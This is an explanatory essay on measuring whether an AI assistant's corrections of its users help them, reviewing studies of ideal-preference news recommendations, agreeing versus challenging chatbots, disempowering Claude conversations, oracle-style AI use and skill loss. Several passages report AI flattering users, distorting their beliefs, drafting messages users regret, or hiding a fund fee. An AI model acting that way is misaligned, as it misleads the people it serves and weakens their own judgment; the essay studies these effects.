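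The most direct way to check whether the assistant shaped its users' endorsements would be to randomize the order of its arguments. With users' general permission, a developer could have the assistant present the case for saving first to a random half of them and the case for spending first to the rest. If 80% of each group then ask for their late orders to wait until morning, the order evidently made little difference, and the developer has some reason to think that the wish was the users' own. If 86% of the first group ask for this and only 14% of the second, their endorsements mostly reflect which argument they heard first. The test can't identify which individual users the assistant swayed, or detect an influence that is the same in both groups, such as the assistant's habit of bringing up money at all.

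If the assistant asks Dana whether to hold the coat until morning and she says yes, it has her permission for that night, even though its question prompted her answer. But it should not store that answer as proof that she wants to be someone who saves, then cite it next month as her own standard when it questions her about a pair of boots.

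## Whether users end up better off

Dana's "yes" permits the assistant to hold the coat order until morning, but she could still end up worse off. She might cancel the order at breakfast and feel pleased with herself, then spend January cold and delete the assistant in the spring. An evaluator would call the correction a success if they asked her at breakfast, but not if they asked her in January.

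### Measures that disagree

Researchers could judge the result in at least six ways:

| Measure | The correction looks good if Dana... | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Cancels the coat | She may only have wanted the messages to stop |
| Enjoyment | Likes talking to the assistant | Flattery is enjoyable too |
| Later regret | Isn't sorry about her decision a month later | Her answer may depend on the weather that day |
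| Felt benefit | Says she is better off | She may say what sounds responsible |
| Willingness to return | Keeps using the assistant | She may no longer trust herself to shop without it |
| Independent skill | Manages her money better without help | She may not care about having the skill |

These measures give different results partly because they apply at different times. Choice and enjoyment can be observed within minutes, but regret can be measured only after the consequences appear, and skill only after the help is withdrawn. The measures also concern different things, so Dana can resent an interruption and still be glad of the decision it led to.

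She wants larger savings, so her balance is a way to check the fund choice that doesn't depend on her feelings. No figure shows whether she should have bought the coat, but her higher-order preferences can be used to help choose a measure. If she wants to become good at handling money, what she does without the assistant matters a great deal. She may be happy to lose that skill, though, if she would rather never think about fees again.

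Every measure also needs a comparison. Suppose Dana regrets one coat in five after a year with the assistant. The assistant has helped her only if she would have regretted more without it.

### What people "ideally" want to read

The largest experiment on serving people's ideals, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023), concerns news articles. It began with a training study of 898 people, who saw 52 social media posts about articles. They rated how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to, and said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers used these answers to train models that predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of ten articles from what she would read or save among the other 42.

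The predictions were rough. The article a model ranked first was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick from ten.

In the main study, 6,488 new people responded to the 42 posts. Each was then randomly assigned to receive one of three recommendations from the remaining ten articles. These were the article the models predicted the person would actually want most, the one they predicted the person would ideally want most, or a random one. Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

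The two models picked the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

| Outcome | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
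| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

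The ratings are on a seven-point scale, and all the differences are statistically significant. Khambatta and colleagues had registered eleven predictions in advance, and ten held. The exception was their prediction that people who received the article they actually wanted would be keener to read similar ones.

The gains are modest. Ideal recommendations raised users' ratings of how much better off they felt by 0.71 points, but the average rating was still just below the middle of the scale. Willingness to use the service again rose by only 0.18.

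Participants had to read either the recommended article or a random one from the ten, and 60% of those with an ideal recommendation chose the random one. Khambatta and colleagues then had everyone read the recommended article, so that differences in who had chosen it wouldn't affect the comparison of reactions. The benefits were similar for people who had turned the article down, but an ordinary app can't make its users read articles they decline.

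It is also unclear what the "ideal" ratings measure. Asking what someone would ideally want comes close to asking about a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense. But a participant could also take the question to be about what she would read if she had more time, or what a sensible adult ought to read.

In the training study, people's ideals were more alike than their actual tastes, which suggests that ideas of respectable reading played some part. Giving everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating would have scored 65.1 out of 100, and tailoring the choice to each person raised this only to 68.3. For actual preferences, tailoring raised the score about twice as much, from 52.5 to 59.1. A common notion of what one should read would produce this pattern, but so would a sincerely shared ideal, such as being good with money.

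Reading the articles hardly affected the comparison. The ideal group's lead on being "better off" was 0.69 points before participants read the articles and 0.71 points afterwards. Participants may have been judging the kind of article more than its effect on them. Someone who thinks people ought to read about personal finance may well say that an article about it made her better off, whether or not she ever uses the tips.

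A better test would let people switch freely between an "actual" and an "ideal" feed for several months, with no researcher asking them about it. If they kept the ideal feed on, that would show they cared about the ideal and didn't only approve of it. The ten-day trial of Compass came closer to this but was far smaller.

The experiment is mainly evidence about correcting users by rearranging what they see. Nobody told the participants that any of their preferences were mistaken, and those in the main study never stated their ideals, which the models inferred from other people's ratings. The results therefore give some reason to offer Dana a feed that favours her ideals, but they don't show that she would benefit from a message about her coat.

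### Agreement and challenge

Hall and Hart tested something closer to that kind of message in an experiment that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. According to Jason Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot affirmed the person's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its usual settings.

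People who talked to the agreeing chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of more mental effort. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the agreeing one on liking, enjoyment and effort.

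So a developer that judged its assistant by enjoyment or return visits would have reason to remove the challenges, and one that judged it by how much users felt they had learned would have reason to add them. But people can feel they have learned something when they haven't. A longer reply may come from someone who is thinking harder or someone who is annoyed and defending herself. The challenging chatbot also disputed people's views whether or not they were wrong, which Dana's assistant would not do.

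The way a chatbot objects affects how people respond. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) reports reactions to chatbots that questioned people's stated choices. One participant found it strange that a chatbot was "questioning my decision not to vote", and another felt that it wasn't doing what they had asked. Some called the tone rude or snarky, and some felt guilty, which made them uncomfortable rather than reflective. Users may therefore give a challenging chatbot a low rating because they disliked its manner, didn't want it to interfere or thought it was wrong, and a developer would need to ask them which.

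Users' high ratings for an AI that agrees with them can hide harm to other people, who don't rate it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, which found that even one conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair the relationship.

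### Approval of conversations that undermine judgment

The largest body of evidence from outside the laboratory is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Values here are principles that guide a person across many situations, so the standard is similar to the one Dana's assistant would apply.

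A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower. They graded each kind of potential on four levels. For value judgments and actions, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values | The AI helps her clarify her goals, and she stays in control |
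| Mild | She sometimes asks what the AI thinks, but remains the authority | She asks for advice on minor decisions |
| Moderate | She regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | She hands over some significant decisions |
| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | She hands over many decisions in different parts of her life |

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. On a test set, over 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe".

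The most common severe risk was that of distorting the user's beliefs, which was present in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Risks were much more common on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

These definitions also apply to an assistant that corrects its user. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, even if it means well. Telling Dana that thrift is the right choice could therefore count as disempowering her, while helping her work out what she is saving for would not.

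Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had already happened. In these, approval ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values. For example, some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

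The low approval for regretted actions is weak evidence that people come to recognize bad help, because Sharma and colleagues identified these cases partly by users' expressed regret. They would have missed anyone who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation to say so. In the December sample, signs of regretted or misaligned actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, which is probably an underestimate. The study also has no later rating of the same conversation.

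The high approval among people with false beliefs matters more for correction. Dana would have given a thumbs up to an assistant that bought her fund without mentioning the fee, because she thought the fund was cheap. Developers can't detect a false preference from a satisfaction rating while the user still believes the falsehood, so they have to check the facts behind the request.

Training on approval may not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts what people will approve of and helps train assistants, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how often the answers were disempowering.

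None of this shows that the users would have been better off if Claude had pushed back. People who want confirmation may be more likely to press the thumbs-up button when they get it. Finding out would require comparing similar users who received different answers.

### Users who saw their own records

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, showed people how they had been using AI and asked what they thought of it. They define "oracle" use as asking an AI for an interpretation, a verdict, a decision or a ready-made message on a personal matter. Asking "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" counts as oracle use, but asking what might affect whether the criticism was fair does not, because the user still has to reach the verdict.

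Fifty-two people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions uploaded their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages in total. They had first ranked their uses from memory, and only 12 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group, they ranked asking for different perspectives second, but it was second to last in the records. They ranked asking the AI to make a decision third, although it was the most frequent use.

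Each person then saw charts of how often they had asked the AI to "tell me what to think or do" and how often they had asked it to help them work it out for themselves. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Of the 52 people, 23 said they used AI more than they would ideally like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would use it less as an oracle, while 7 wanted to expand their use of AI. When asked how an AI should answer personal questions, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions, 6 leaned towards being told what to do and 24 wanted an equal balance.

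This is better evidence of higher-order preferences than the ideal ratings of news articles, because participants judged a real habit of their own. The method also resembles showing Dana a conflict and letting her judge it. Most participants were surprised by their records, so they could not have reported the conflict before seeing them.

Nineteen of the 52 participants (37%) wanted to change, but in a sample this small, the share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 50%. The researchers invited 139 eligible people to donate their histories, and the 52 who did may have been unusually curious about their habits. "Help me work it out myself" also sounds more admirable than the alternative, so social desirability may again explain some of the dissatisfaction.

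The study recorded participants' intentions but did not follow up on them. One participant said they let the AI decide when they are under stress but prefer to work things out themselves when life returns to normal. An intention formed in a calm period may not last into the next crisis, and it isn't obvious that it should.

Cheng and colleagues also retrained some models to give fewer verdicts and had 198 people compare the new answers with the originals. People chose the new answer 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The difference between the two results is unlikely to be chance, but the 53% by itself could be. Asking the second question therefore removed people's preference for verdicts without clearly reversing it.

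Challenging people doesn't seem to stop them from asking a chatbot for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues also reanalysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a flattering, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. Oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Hall and Hart's results suggest that people may think harder when a chatbot disputes their views, but they may still keep asking it for verdicts.

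### What people can do afterwards

Help can also leave a person less able to manage without it, even if she is glad to have it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 1,222 people. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" to get them. After 11 or 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions, five with help and then three without.

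Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results for the last three problems:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
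| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but those with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap in solving fell from 17 points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

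In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. This might mean hints do less harm, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, well above the group that never had it. They couldn't have learned fractions from an AI they didn't use, so at least part of that difference must come from differences between the people in the two groups.

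The sessions lasted around 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade by the next day or grow with daily use. The AI also wasn't correcting people, since it supplied answers before they had made a mistake. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab came closer to testing correction in a month-long study of 67 people. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged them again. The chatbot helped them spot false items during the conversation, but they didn't necessarily get better at spotting them alone, and some got worse the more they used the chatbot.

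An assistant that tells Dana about every high fee might likewise save her money for years without her learning to check for one. Whether that matters depends partly on what she wants. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see her situation accurately or to act on her values, so losing the ability to navigate by the stars usually wouldn't count for someone who has GPS. If Dana wants to understand her own investments, the assistant could tell her both the fee and where it found the figure. That might help her find the next fee herself, though none of these experiments tested giving both.

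### Testing correction directly

A developer could measure the effect of correction with a trial among users who had agreed to take part. Each time the assistant detected a conflict between an order for clothes and a goal the user had set, chance would decide whether it mentioned the conflict. A month later, someone other than the assistant would ask all of the users whether they regretted their decisions, including those who hadn't bought anything. Suppose the results were these:

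| | Conflict mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 500 | 500 |
| Bought | 300 | 400 |
| Bought and regretted it | 45 | 100 |
| Didn't buy | 200 | 100 |
| Didn't buy and regretted it | 40 | 10 |
| All regretted decisions | 85 (17%) | 110 (22%) |

Among buyers, regret falls from 25% to 15%. Among all users it falls only from 22% to 17%, because some who held back wish they had bought the coat. A developer that surveyed only buyers would make the benefit look twice as large as it is. With 500 decisions in each group, the five-point difference among all users would be barely distinguishable from chance.

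It wouldn't be enough to ask users whether the assistant had been helpful, since most people said so even of advisers with hidden aims.

The same trial would be wrong for the fund, because leaving half of the users unaware of a 1.5% fee could cost each of them thousands of dollars. But the developer could tell everyone the fee and show a random half how to find it themselves. A year later, both groups could choose between unfamiliar funds without the assistant, in an exercise with no money at stake. If the users who were taught avoided more of the expensive funds, the developer could offer the lesson to all users, and Dana could decline it if she only wanted to know the fee.
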